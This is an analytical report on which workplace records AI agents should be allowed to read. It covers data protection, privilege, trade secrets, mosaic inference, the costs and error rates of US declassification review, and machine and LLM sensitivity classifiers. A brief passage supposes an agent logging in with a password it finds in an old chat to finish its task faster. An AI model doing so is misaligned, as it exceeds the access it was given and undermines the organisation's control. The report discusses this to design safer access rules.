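Data protection law in the European Union and Britain requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them, a principle called purpose limitation. Processing includes retrieval, consultation and use, so an agent that searches sick notes is already processing them. Reading them to arrange cover for absent staff is probably within the original purpose. If the agent reads them while helping a manager choose whom to promote, the organisation may have broken the law even if the answer never mentions illness. Hiring an outside company to run the agent is not in itself a breach, since a supplier may process data on the organisation's instructions under a suitable contract.

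Under EU whistleblower law, only staff authorised to receive or follow up reports may learn who reported wrongdoing, unless that person explicitly consents to wider disclosure. The protection also covers any information from which others could deduce the person's identity. Removing the name from a complaint is therefore not enough if the text mentions a night shift that only two people worked.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and a client who shares the advice with outsiders can lose that protection. In February 2026, the US federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, which he had consulted without instructions from his lawyers, were not privileged. Rakoff noted that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy gave the defendant no reasonable expectation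 of confidentiality. The ruling is a poor guide for a company whose lawyers use an agent under a contract that guarantees secrecy, but it gives companies a reason to keep legal advice out of tools that staff have signed up for themselves.

American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and European law requires reasonable steps in the circumstances. Letting a supplier's agent read a formula under a confidentiality agreement probably meets that standard, since companies routinely share secrets with contractors on such terms. A company that left the formula within reach of every employee's agent would have more trouble persuading a judge that it had tried to protect it, so broad access could weaken its legal claim even without a leak.

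An information barrier stops one group in a firm from learning what another group knows. In a bank, the staff who advise on a takeover must not tip off the staff who trade shares. An agent that serves only the advisers can safely read everything about the deal. But an agent that serves both groups from a shared memory could steer a trader towards the target company's shares without quoting any document, and the bank would struggle to show that the trade was independent. Blocking access to the files does not help much if the memory still holds what the agent learned from them.

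The case for withholding passwords doesn't depend on the law. An agent that finds a password in an old chat can log in with it, and may do so because that is the quickest way to finish its task. Few other leaks are as easy to fix, since someone can change the password in a minute. But agents hardly ever have a good reason to find passwords by searching, so very little is lost by withholding them.

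### Records that are wrong rather than secret

Being out of date can be a reason to withhold a document from an agent, because someone who asks the agent how many days of leave they have wants the current rule and may act on the answer without checking. No freedom of information law exempts a document on that ground. Readers of an archive expect old papers, and a repealed rule interests a historian as much as a current one.

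A travel policy from 2021 becomes more misleading with each later revision, whereas most secrets do less harm as time passes. Copies of the old policy also remain in the organisation after it is removed from the staff website. Moss and Gollins describe how email leaves copies on the servers of everyone who received a message, and how officials now develop policy through long email threads. An agent that searches mailboxes may find dozens of copies of the old policy and one of the new.

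Blocking every superseded policy would also be a mistake. If an employee disputes an expense claim from 2021, the 2021 policy applies. An organisation could leave old versions out of ordinary searches but let the agent open them for questions about the past, provided each version shows the dates when it was in force.

Drafts need a similar status label. The Supreme Court's reasoning about the wildlife opinions also applies to shared folders, where the newest file may be an abandoned proposal. Neither the date nor the word "final" in a file name shows that anyone approved it (the file in the sketch about Brenda was called "Restructuring Final V3"). A note of who approved a document, and when, would be more informative. If a draft's only risk is confusion, such a note may make withholding it unnecessary.

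### Why the subject does not settle the matter

So far the catalogue sorts records mainly by subject. Moss and Gollins argue that the exemptions in the British Act mislead by appearing to suggest that a document's subject is what makes it sensitive. They support the argument with four invented cases, each of which changes a single circumstance:

- **Author.** A journalist's informed guess about a weapon's capabilities is harmless in a government file. The identical text from a civil servant could be extremely sensitive, because the author's position confirms it.
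- **Time.** A commercial agreement that will move markets is sensitive until the companies announce it, and public knowledge afterwards.
- **Other party.** An arms deal with a friendly democracy may attract little attention, while the same deal with an oppressive dynasty could be highly sensitive.
- **Setting.** Readers accept a seventeenth-century description of a religious minority as a historical document. They would react very differently if someone published the same words today.

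They add that sensitivity depends on the place of review, since Scotland's exemptions differ from those in the rest of the United Kingdom, and those in more distant countries differ more. Sensitivity thus depends on who said what to whom, when, in what context, and under whose law. Usually the text itself contains only what was said. The system may hold the author, recipients and date, though Moss and Gollins call such data notoriously unreliable, and the wider context is generally missing.

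Subject still has some use as a guide, despite their examples. Among a thousand files on dismissals, more will be sensitive than among a thousand on car parking, so someone with little time should start with the dismissals. But the argument is a reason not to make subject the final test, because in companies too, a paragraph about a product's faults means something different in a customer's public review than in an engineer's report.

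Helen Nissenbaum, an American philosopher of technology, reached a similar view by studying privacy. Under her theory of contextual integrity, sharing information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people first shared it. In Fu and colleagues' account of the theory, any flow of information has five parts: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes. For example, a payroll office may send an employee's salary to the employee's manager in confidence. Sharing the same figure would break a norm if the recipient were the whole department, or if the terms changed from confidence to general announcement.

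The theory rejects a simple division between public and private. *Of Provenance and Privacy* (Bingo, 2011), which applies the theory to archives, gives Nissenbaum's example of a nightclub, whose patrons may not mind being seen by other patrons but could reasonably object to a report of their behaviour elsewhere. Another example is Linda Tripp, who secretly recorded calls in which her friend Monica Lewinsky discussed her affair with President Clinton, and gave the tapes to investigators. The information was not wholly secret, since Lewinsky had chosen to tell Tripp, but Tripp broke the terms of the friendship by recording it and passing it on.

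Bingo values the theory because it lets archivists find risky papers without reading them all. He discusses the papers of Patrick Balfour, Lord Kinross, a travel writer whose correspondents included living gay men, some of whom may not have been open about being gay. Kinross's role as a confidant would alert an archivist to the risk, though his travel writing would not, so an archivist can ask a donor who confided in the person and how. A company can ask the same about its own staff. The mailboxes of a union representative, a staff counsellor or a chief executive's assistant will contain confidences, whatever subjects their job titles suggest.

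The theory is hard to apply to agents because it requires a recipient, and an agent may or may not be one. If the agent is merely Alice's tool, no information flows until it writes to Bob, so its reading is harmless. If it keeps what it reads, serves other people or runs on another company's computers, it is more like a new recipient, and the terms on which Alice's colleagues wrote to her may not cover it. Many office agents seem closer to the second description. Treating an agent as a recipient also explains why reading alone matters for some kinds of record, since each of the laws on access restricts who may hold information or what they may use it for.

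Nissenbaum acknowledges that contextual integrity favours existing habits. If staff have always kept their team's mistakes to themselves, an agent that shares them with other teams breaks a norm, even though the organisation would be better off. She therefore also asks how a new flow of information affects fairness, power and people's welfare, and whether it serves the goals of the setting the information came from. Bingo notes that the Freedom of Information Act broke established norms about government papers, and that its benefits justified the breach. He adds a default that an archivist who wants to restrict a record should have to show why the risk outweighs the duty to give access. Companies owe their staff no such duty, but the same default would protect against needless withholding.

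### Harmless records that add up

A record can pass every test in the catalogue and still help to reveal a secret. Gollins and colleagues warn that apparently innocuous statements can cause serious breaches when someone combines them with open information. Moss and Gollins observe that investigative journalists and security services do this routinely. Bingo quotes the ethicist Jonathan Schonscheck, who compares facts to tiles that new technology assembles into mosaics instead of leaving in piles. Lawyers use the same image in the mosaic theory, the argument that a government may withhold an item that is harmless on its own because an adversary could combine it with others.

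American classification rules limit the argument. Under a NASA regulation headed *Compilation*, which follows the presidential order on classification, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for secrecy and that the individual items do not already reveal. A telephone directory and a list of building numbers would not qualify just by being in the same folder, but they might if together they showed which office ran a secret programme.

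*The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), by the American legal scholar David Pozen, examines how agencies used the argument. Pozen accepted that the theory is essentially valid but criticised how the government had applied it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An official can nearly always imagine an adversary who is missing only the piece of information being withheld, and an outsider cannot prove otherwise without seeing the rest of the information. Pozen concluded that such claims were unfalsifiable and open to abuse, and wanted judges to examine them more closely instead of deferring to the agencies.

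Language models make the danger more realistic. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models people's Reddit comments and asked for facts such as where the writers lived. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and the model infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. Nobody checking that comment for sensitive information would have marked it. More recently, *Profiling for Pennies* found that models with web search could assemble a profile cheaply.

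An organisation can use the same ability to partly answer Pozen. A manager who claims that harmless files would together expose a secret can have an agent try to work out the secret from those files alone. If repeated attempts fail, the claim looks weak, though a better model might later succeed. An agent that succeeds will also show which files it relied on.

Even if Brenda's employer had locked the restructuring plan properly, her agent could still reach three other records. In a notice, the building managers announce that contractors will clear the 40 desks on the second floor on 27 February. The spring staffing sheet lists projects from March for 33 of the 40 people who sit there and none for the other seven. The HR director's calendar, which all staff can see, shows seven half-hour meetings on 12 February titled "Individual consultation".

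Each record has an ordinary explanation. The floor may be getting a new carpet, people are often between projects, and HR directors regularly hold meetings. But if Brenda is one of the seven and asks what she should plan for in the spring, an agent that retrieves all three records can match seven people to seven meetings held two weeks before the desks are removed. That match meets both of NASA's conditions, if they are applied to what the company considers secret instead of what the government does, because it links named people to dismissals and no single record does so.

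The inference could also be wrong. One of the seven might be starting parental leave, and one of the meetings might be for somebody on another floor. An employee who reads a confident claim that she is about to lose her job suffers whether or not it is true, and so may the colleague she tells.

If the company blocked all three records, managers would lose the staffing sheet they use every week and staff would not know when to empty their drawers. It would do better to hide the titles of the HR director's meetings until the announcement and leave the times visible. The agent could still report that seven people have no project in March, which was no secret, but a new carpet would explain the remaining two records as well as dismissals would.

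Searching the files for such combinations would be hopeless, because a thousand records make about 166 million possible sets of three. The people who wrote the restructuring plan can start from the secret instead, since they know what it is, who has booked rooms or ordered work because of it, and the date it will stop mattering.

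## What does review by people cost, and how often are reviewers wrong?

The most direct way to find sensitive records is to have people read them. The American government has done this with its old secret files for decades, and the work is similar to sorting a shared drive. Official overseers and outside historians have published figures on its cost and the mistakes reviewers made.

### From reading to release

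In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president on opening secret records, described how most agencies review a file. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises how agencies handle secrets, described what happens to the file at the National Archives in ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006). The usual steps are these:

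1. The reviewer reads the record page by page and line by line.
2. The reviewer compares each passage with the agency's written guide to what must stay secret, and judges whether it still needs protection.
3. The reviewer blacks out the sensitive passages or, if too little would remain, withholds the whole record.
4. For each gap, the reviewer names the exemption that justifies it.
5. If a passage came from another agency or concerns its work, the reviewer refers the record to that agency. If several agencies have an interest, they take turns.
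6. Colleagues check a share of the decisions. Archive staff then take the withheld pages out of the box, put a notice in their place and return the box to the shelf.

The text left after a passage is blacked out can reveal what was removed. *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006) gives an example. William Burr works at the National Security Archive, a private research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy. The group had obtained a 1968 list of American arrangements for nuclear weapons in other countries. The Pentagon had removed almost everything, including the countries' names, citing exemptions for war plans, diplomatic relations and nuclear secrets. But the sections seemed to run in alphabetical order, and one still mentioned a "consent agreement" of 13 January 1962. Burr knew that the United States and Italy had signed such an agreement that day, so he could identify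 the country as Italy.

Referring a document to another agency can add years to its review. The board found that agencies waited for each other under little pressure to hurry. It also found that they rarely shared their guides because they feared losing control of their information, so reviewers often did not know what another agency considered sensitive.

The board estimated that one full-time employee could review ten four-drawer filing cabinets a year. If a cabinet holds about 10,000 sheets, that is 100,000 pages a year, or roughly a page a minute.

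Some of this labour is optional. The 25-year deadline for declassification takes effect even if nobody reads the records. According to ISOO, its drafters expected agencies to read only where necessary and accepted that some secrets would get out. The board found that agencies had instead built a process that tolerated no risk, in which reviewers routinely withheld information without considering whether its release would do harm.

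### More pages than reviewers

The State Department could review at most eight million pages a year, according to Jeffery Charlston, who ran its review programme (American Historical Association, 2023). He counts a terabyte as about 6.5 million pages. The Clinton presidential library holds roughly 4 terabytes of digital records, the George W. Bush library 80 and the Obama library 250. The Obama records would therefore come to about 1.6 billion pages, which the department would need about 200 years to review at its maximum rate.

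That figure is too high as a forecast because the State Department would not have to review everything in the library. But the volume grew more than sixtyfold in two presidencies, and no agency can hire at that rate. Charlston also expected the number of diplomatic cables due for review to rise from just over 100,000 a year to more than 650,000 by 2030. The department has since started using machine learning to help review them.

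The board's more dramatic example was an intelligence agency that was accumulating a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of classified data every 18 months. The board equated this with 20 million filing cabinets and calculated that the agency would need two million employees to review it. This seems to assume that the petabyte contains only plain text. By Charlston's conversion, it would be about 6.5 billion pages, which would take one person 65,000 years to review at the board's pace. Even this smaller estimate is far more than the available staff could review. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counted the equivalent of 1,384 full-time declassification staff in the whole government, of whom 539 worked on freedom of information requests.

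Nobody seems to know what this review costs. Agencies report their spending on the secrecy system to ISOO every year, but the numbers swing too widely for the office to draw conclusions from them. Reported spending on security clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether the spending had changed or only the accounting.

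In 2006 the National Archives had a backlog of an estimated 450 million pages that agencies had reviewed but its own staff had not finished processing. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board put the backlog at about 400 million pages more than 25 years old. Some of these were waiting for privacy checks, nuclear-information checks or ordinary archival sorting, not only for a decision about secrecy. The president wanted the backlog cleared by the end of 2013, but the board doubted this would happen. In the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), members called for modern systems and better funding but gave no page count. ISOO has proposed scrapping the current system of automatic declassification because it cannot keep up with the paper records, let alone the digital ones, and most of them will probably never be opened.

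NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA* reports that the State Department's backlog of overdue freedom of information requests grew from more than 21,000 to more than 27,000 in the year to September 2025, and the Defense Department's grew by 42 per cent. Former officials and lawyers blamed staff cuts and political pressure, so the figures reflect staffing as much as the difficulty of the work. The Energy Department, whose overdue requests rose from 1,629 to 2,277, has tried to shorten its queue by closing requests filed before October 2024 unless the requester emails to object.

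The National Archives puts requests it estimates at more than 3,000 pages in its slowest queue and invites requesters to narrow them, according to a sample letter in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026). An organisation that withholds every file from its agents until someone has reviewed it would create a similar queue, and the wait could be long if reviewers read a page a minute.

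### Searching 204 million open pages for nuclear secrets

In 1998 the US Congress, worried about Chinese nuclear spying and accidental releases of secrets, ordered the Energy Department to check records that other agencies had already declassified, some of which had been on the open shelves of the National Archives for years. From 1999 the department's reviewers looked for two kinds of information. Restricted Data covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material in them. Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name, covers the weapons' military use, such as how many there were and where the armed forces kept them.

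By August 2006, Burr reported, the reviewers had covered more than 204 million pages and found 2,766 documents with such information in them. They withdrew 6,640 pages, at a total cost of $21.7 million. Burr's figures lead to these averages:

- Finding each document cost almost $8,000.
- Finding each withdrawn page cost about $3,300.
- Each page examined cost nearly 11 cents. (Burr gives "about 9 cents", but that does not match his total.)
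- About one page in 30,000 should not have been open.

Whether $3,300 a page was too much depends on what the pages contained. The 25 documents reported in the Department of Energy's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) included details of weapon weights and materials that could have helped someone build a bomb. They had been open for one to four years, though the department had no direct evidence that anyone had obtained the secrets. But about two-thirds of all the pages withdrawn by 2006 held only Formerly Restricted Data. Burr suspected that many of these covered where the United States had kept weapons during the Cold War, and Canada had already opened its own files on that subject. If only the 2,314 pages of Restricted Data were worth finding, each cost about $9,400.

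The rate varied widely around the average of one in 30,000. The Department of Energy's 1999 report covered 52 million pages, of which about 40 were classified, or one in 1.3 million. In another early batch of some 100 million pages, the department found 840, or one in 119,000. The rate was far higher in smaller batches. The department found 574 in a batch of 1.28 million pages, or one in about 2,200. *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006) gives a figure of 736 in about 465,000, or one in 630. The department found another 1,193 in a later batch of four million pages.

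Some collections no doubt contained more secrets than others, but the reviewers may also have looked harder at some than at others. ISOO reported that the Department of Energy had re-reviewed just over 35 million pages by April 2006, far below Burr's figure of 204 million. The difference is probably because the staff surveyed most of the boxes quickly and read only the suspicious ones closely. The pace also suggests this. The department had 44 reviewers at one stage, and if that number had stayed constant, each would have covered more than half a million pages a year, over five times the board's estimate for ordinary review. ISOO recommended the department's survey methods to other agencies as a way of deciding where to look.

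If the reviewers did skim most of the pages, the true share of misplaced secrets is probably higher than one in 30,000, because people miss things when they skim. The figure covers only secrets that earlier reviewers missed and excludes those they caught. A company would likely find a much higher share of sensitive material in files that nobody has ever checked.

The same reviewers also checked records that other agencies had declassified but not yet put on the shelves. They stopped the release of about 2,250 documents, nearly as many as they had found on the open shelves by 2006. Because these documents had not yet been released, outsiders had had no chance to copy them.

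Burr doubted that a foreign government would have found these few sensitive records among everything else in the archives. That doubt was reasonable for paper in boxes, but an organisation whose agents search by meaning cannot rely on sensitive records being hard to find.

### Records withdrawn for no good reason

The Energy Department's project was one of several. In December 2005 the researcher Matthew Aid complained that historical records had disappeared from the open shelves of the National Archives. ISOO investigated and counted ten efforts since 1999 in which agencies, or the archive's own staff, had rechecked open records for secrets. They had withdrawn at least 25,315 records, not counting those that the Energy Department removed for nuclear secrets.

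ISOO examined a sample of 1,353. It counted a withdrawal as right if at least some of the record clearly met the standards for secrecy, and wrong if none of it did or if the agency had broken the rules for making a record secret again. Doubtful cases went into a third group. Of the whole sample, 64 per cent of withdrawals were right, 24 per cent clearly wrong and 12 per cent questionable. The results varied greatly between the five efforts sampled:

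| Who withdrew the records | Records withdrawn | Records sampled | Right | Questionable | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, from State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| National Archives staff, Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, after a researcher's collection appeared online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
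| Federal Emergency Management Agency, Eisenhower Library | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 24 per cent figure applies only to the sample. The Air Force was responsible for 70 per cent of all withdrawals but only 30 per cent of the sample. ISOO counted all 134 emergency management records as wrong because the rules at the time forbade the agency to reclassify them, even if their contents deserved protection. Weighting each result by the number of records withdrawn gives about 12 per cent clearly wrong and 17 per cent questionable.

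ISOO was also generous to the agencies in counting a withdrawal as correct if the record contained even one secret word. After the CIA learned of the online collection, it withdrew many records solely because an official's name was on the list of people who had received a copy. In many of these cases the document had never been secret and the name was handwritten in the margin. The agency could have blacked out the name and left the rest open.

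The CIA also withdrew some State Department records that it knew contained no secrets, so that nobody could work out from the gaps which ones did. A company that blocks a whole folder to conceal which file is sensitive is doing the same. In other cases reviewers did not know that their own agency had already released a record. The CIA had released 28 of the 254 records in the online group under the Freedom of Information Act.

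ISOO also found that agencies were more likely to withdraw a record wrongly when the supposed secret belonged to another agency than when it was their own. So a company should probably have its legal department review legal files and HR review personnel files, instead of having one central team review everything. ISOO found too that reviewers had often asked whether they could keep a record secret but seldom whether they should, even when a published official history contained the same information.

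The audit is also evidence of wrong releases, since most of the withdrawn records did contain something secret. In the State Department's intelligence files, a breakdown in communication between a reviewer and the archive had reversed some of the decisions, although nobody had misjudged the records' contents. Records that the agencies meant to open stayed closed, and records that they meant to keep closed were released. A company can make the same kind of mistake if it reviews a list carefully but mistypes an access rule.

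### When a second reviewer looks again

In 2002, staff at the Kennedy Library worried that colleagues had exceeded their authority when declassifying documents in the 1990s. Experienced reviewers went quickly through nearly 200,000 pages and flagged 405 documents, which the library sent to the agencies whose secrets might be in them. By the time of the audit, the agencies had decided on 399 of these. They found that 319 needed no protection, 62 needed partial protection and 18 needed full protection.

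Precision, the share of flagged items that turn out to be sensitive, was 20 per cent here. Low precision is acceptable in a quick first pass, which is meant to pick out anything doubtful for someone better informed to review. If the library had treated the flags as final, four out of five of the documents it closed would have been harmless. Yet ISOO judged 98 per cent of its own sample of the library's withdrawals to be right. It did not explain the difference, which may reflect a sample weighted towards records still awaiting a decision, or agencies' willingness to open records that the rules would have let them keep closed.

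When few pages are sensitive, even an accurate reviewer is likely to flag many harmless pages for each sensitive one. If one page in 30,000 is sensitive, as in the Energy Department's search, and a reviewer wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000, the reviewer will raise about 30 false alarms for every sensitive page found.

Sometimes two reviewers reach different decisions on the same document. Burr compared two copies of a 1964 memo on nuclear forces by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, one declassified in 1999 and the other in 2006. The copies differed on many pages, and in 2006 reviewers blacked out numbers of bombers and missiles. Reviewers also blacked out such numbers in Henry Kissinger's notes for a 1974 meeting of the National Security Council, although the Ford Library's website carried minutes in which Kissinger read nearly all of them aloud. They also removed charts taken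 from a public report to Congress, which the Pentagon restored on appeal. Burr blamed stricter and unrealistic guidelines, which reviewers seem to have applied without checking what was already public.

Poor guides make disagreement likely. In 2024 ISOO examined nine of the guides that tell officials what to classify and found fault with eight. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the user. Its inspectors also found errors in 34 per cent of the 161 classified documents they checked. The most common error was a missing list of sources, and a document with that error may still be correctly classified.

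People who are refused a classified record can appeal to the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), where officials from several departments decide by majority vote. *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success?* (2017), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, gives totals for the panel's first two decades. Slides from ISCAP (2019) cover 2018 and 2019, and the Information Security Oversight Office's (ISOO) annual report covers 2024.

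| Fiscal years | Documents decided | Opened in full | Opened in part | Agency upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2015 | over 2,400 | 694 | over 1,100 | about 600 |
| 2018 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 |
| 2019 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 |
| 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 |

In most of these periods the panel opened at least part of roughly three-quarters of the documents, and in 2019 just over half. These figures don't measure how often agencies are wrong about their secrets overall, because people appeal when they think they can win. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes a small group of researchers who dominate the process and presumably know what to look for. Time also passes before the panel decides. One case settled in 2024, about American involvement in Laos in 1961, had been waiting since 2014, judging by its case number. Some secrets may have been worth keeping when the agency refused and harmless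 by the time the panel voted.

Requests to the agencies themselves show a similar pattern. infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President FY2014* (2015) reports that in the 2014 fiscal year agencies declassified 43 per cent of the pages they read in routine reviews of old records, but released at least part of 94 per cent of the pages when somebody had asked for particular records. The two sets of records were different, and a page released in part may be mostly blacked out. The gap still suggests that agencies withhold more when nobody has asked for the records, which is normally the case for a file that an AI agent cannot see.

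Slow appeals correct few errors. In 2024, the panel that hears declassification appeals decided 14, closed another 44 without a decision and received 34 new ones, with about 1,200 pending. More than half of its cases reached it because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Rules that ISOO (2026) issued in August let the panel send such cases back to the agency, and require agencies to rewrite their guides to match the panel's decisions. Companies should likewise update their access rules after a successful appeal. If an employee proves that a harmless file was blocked, correcting the rule that blocked it will also give the agent access to every similar file.

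### What a company can measure for itself

Suppose Brenda's employer holds five million pages of email, files and chat. Fifty people reading a page a minute would need a year to get through them, and by then the staff would have written many more. At the Energy Department's 11 cents a page, the review would cost about $530,000 in the prices of twenty years ago, but that rate covered a quick search for one subject. The company would have to look for personal data, legal advice, deals and much else, and decide who may see each record as well as whether it is sensitive.

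A company's error rates could be better or worse than the government's. Most of the records in these studies were decades old, and many of their secrets were no longer sensitive, whereas a company's files are full of current business. But a company's reviewers can usually ask the person who wrote a document what it means and who needs it, which is impossible with a memo from 1964.

An organisation can estimate how often its reviewers wrongly withhold files by having someone who knows the business recheck 400 withheld files chosen at random. This would give the error rate to within about five percentage points. If the files average ten pages, this would take one person about two weeks.

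Wrong releases are harder to measure because they are scattered through a much larger pile. If one released page in 30,000 is sensitive, a checker would have to read about 90,000 pages, most of a year's work, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. It makes more sense for the company to test the reviewers directly, by slipping documents it already knows to be sensitive into their piles and counting how many they catch. The share they catch is called recall, and it can't be worked out from any of the American figures.

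## How well do machines recognise sensitive material?

A sensitivity classifier is a program that predicts whether a text is sensitive. Most classifiers learn to imitate people's decisions. Researchers can test classifiers and human reviewers in the same way, by giving them records whose sensitivity somebody has already judged and counting the mistakes.

### How a classifier learns

The simplest kind works as follows:

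1. People mark a set of records as sensitive or harmless.
2. The program turns each record into numbers, usually by counting how often each word occurs.
3. It gives every word a weight and adjusts the weights until they reproduce the people's decisions as closely as possible.
4. For a new record, it combines the weights of the words into a score, typically between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the program picks a threshold, and the program flags every record that scores above it.

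Researchers hold back some of the marked records to test the program, since it could do well on the others just by memorising them.

Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, trained classifiers to find deliberative paragraphs in papers from the Clinton White House. Before the work began, a lawyer with long experience of freedom of information cases had drawn up twelve keywords for the same purpose. Only one of them, "option", was among the 20 words that one classifier weighted most heavily, which also included "counter" and "idea". The keywords found about a third of the deliberative paragraphs, while the trained classifiers found more than 70 per cent.

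Word counts ignore context. BERT, an early language model, takes account of the words on either side of each word, and researchers adapt it by training it further on marked records. They can also skip this training and ask a large language model whether a text is sensitive.

### Keeping score

Suppose a company has 100 records, of which ten are sensitive. A classifier flags 16 records, and eight of those are sensitive. Researchers would describe its performance with these measures:

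- **Recall** is the share of sensitive records that it catches: 8 out of 10, or 0.80.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are right: 8 out of 16, or 0.50.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and the share of harmless records that it leaves alone. It leaves 82 of the 90 harmless records alone, or 0.91, so its balanced accuracy is 0.86.
- **F2** combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one score that gives recall more weight. The formula is 5PR / (4P + R), which gives 0.71 here. If the precision were 0.80 and the recall 0.50, F2 would be only 0.54.

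Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 90 per cent in this example. A program that flagged nothing would also score 90 per cent, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

Larooij and Graus prefer recall and F2 because failing to redact a sensitive passage can do much more harm than redacting too much. That preference is reasonable for documents released to the public, but less obviously right for an agent inside a company, where every false alarm wrongly withholds information.

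### The first attempts

In *Towards a Classifier for Digital Sensitivity Review* (2014), McDonald, Macdonald and colleagues tested a classifier that used word counts on 1,111 British government records that 17 assessors had judged. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 for personal information, but only 0.62 for information that could harm international relations. For personal information, it found 56 per cent of the sensitive records, and 38 per cent of the records it flagged were sensitive. When the researchers added the number of people named in each record, balanced accuracy for personal information fell to 0.64, probably because many mentions of a name reveal nothing personal.

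Souza, Coelho and colleagues used far more material in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s that still carried officials' secrecy markings. A combination of seven classifiers, using the text, sender, recipient, subject and other details, found 90 per cent of the classified cables with fewer than 11 per cent false positives. The sender and recipient alone identified 95 per cent of the restricted cables, but a third of the flags were wrong. This second result fits Moss and Gollins's argument that sensitivity depends on who is writing to whom. The classifiers did worst with the marking "Limited Official Use", which had no official definition.

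Baron and his co-authors tested whether a classifier trained on one person's files would work on another's. Most of their documents came from Elena Kagan, then a White House lawyer and now a Supreme Court justice, and the rest from her colleague Cynthia Rice. They scored the results with F1, which, unlike F2, weights recall and precision equally. The best classifiers trained and tested on the same person's files, labelled by the same reviewer, scored between 0.70 and 0.83. The best classifier trained on Kagan's files scored 0.57 on Rice's, and the best trained on Rice's scored 0.54 on Kagan's. Flagging every paragraph in those two tests would have scored 0.39 and 0.49.

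Even that advantage came partly from email headers and signature blocks, which are clearly not deliberation. In the cases that Baron and colleagues retested without them, no classifier did better than flagging everything when it was tested on a new person's files or against a new reviewer's judgements.

The word weights suggest why. Besides "option" and "idea", the classifier gave high weights to "vouchers" and "accreditation", which reflect what Kagan was working on more than how officials deliberate. A company that trains a classifier on its legal department's files should expect similar trouble when applying it to the sales team's files.

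### Asking a language model

Larooij and Graus tested whether a language model could avoid this problem, since it needs no training on anyone's files. They used 4,502 sentences from the same White House papers, which other researchers had re-marked individually. Those researchers judged each sentence without the surrounding memo and marked 1,291 (29 per cent) as deliberative, meaning broadly that the sentence expressed a recommendation or opinion about something undecided.

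The study compared two models. Qwen3.5 9B is small enough to run on a single graphics card in an office. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an inexpensive commercial model that Google runs on its own computers. The researchers put the question to each in eight ways:

1. **Plain question:** ask whether the sentence would be deliberative under the exemption.
2. **Random examples:** add five marked sentences from other batches of files.
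3. **Hard examples:** use five sentences that the model got wrong when asked the plain question.
4. **Reasoning:** make the model state whether the matter is still undecided, then whether the sentence expresses an opinion, and only then answer.
5. **Reasoning with hard examples:** combine the two.
6. **Vote:** show the first answer to a second copy of the model, and let a third copy settle any disagreement.
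7. **Critic and judge:** have a second copy look for flaws in the first copy's reasoning, and a third decide if they disagree.
8. **Critic and judge with hard examples:** give the first copy the hard examples as well.

The table compares some of the results with those of two classifiers that earlier researchers had trained on the same sentences.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
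| Trained word-count classifier | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Trained BERT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Local model, plain question | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Local model, reasoning | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Local model, reasoning with hard examples | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Local model, vote | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Commercial model, plain question | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Commercial model, reasoning with hard examples | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

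Reasoning with hard examples raised the small model's recall from 0.46 to 0.80. The commercial model did best with the plain question, and every elaboration lowered its recall. With the best method for each, the two models performed almost equally well.

Adding more copies of the local model made its recall much worse, because the critics too often labelled sensitive sentences harmless. In the disagreements that the judge settled in the critic's favour, the critic had cleared 1,087 sentences that the first copy had flagged, 611 of them correctly and 476 wrongly.

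Whether the best local method beats BERT depends on the measure. It found 9 percentage points more of the deliberative sentences, but its precision was 19 points lower and its F1 was 0.65 against BERT's 0.72. F2 also favours methods that flag many sentences. Because 29 per cent of the sentences were deliberative, a program that flagged every sentence would have an F2 of 0.67, not far below the best local method's 0.73. BERT's recall also depends partly on its threshold, since a lower one would catch more deliberative sentences and raise more false alarms.

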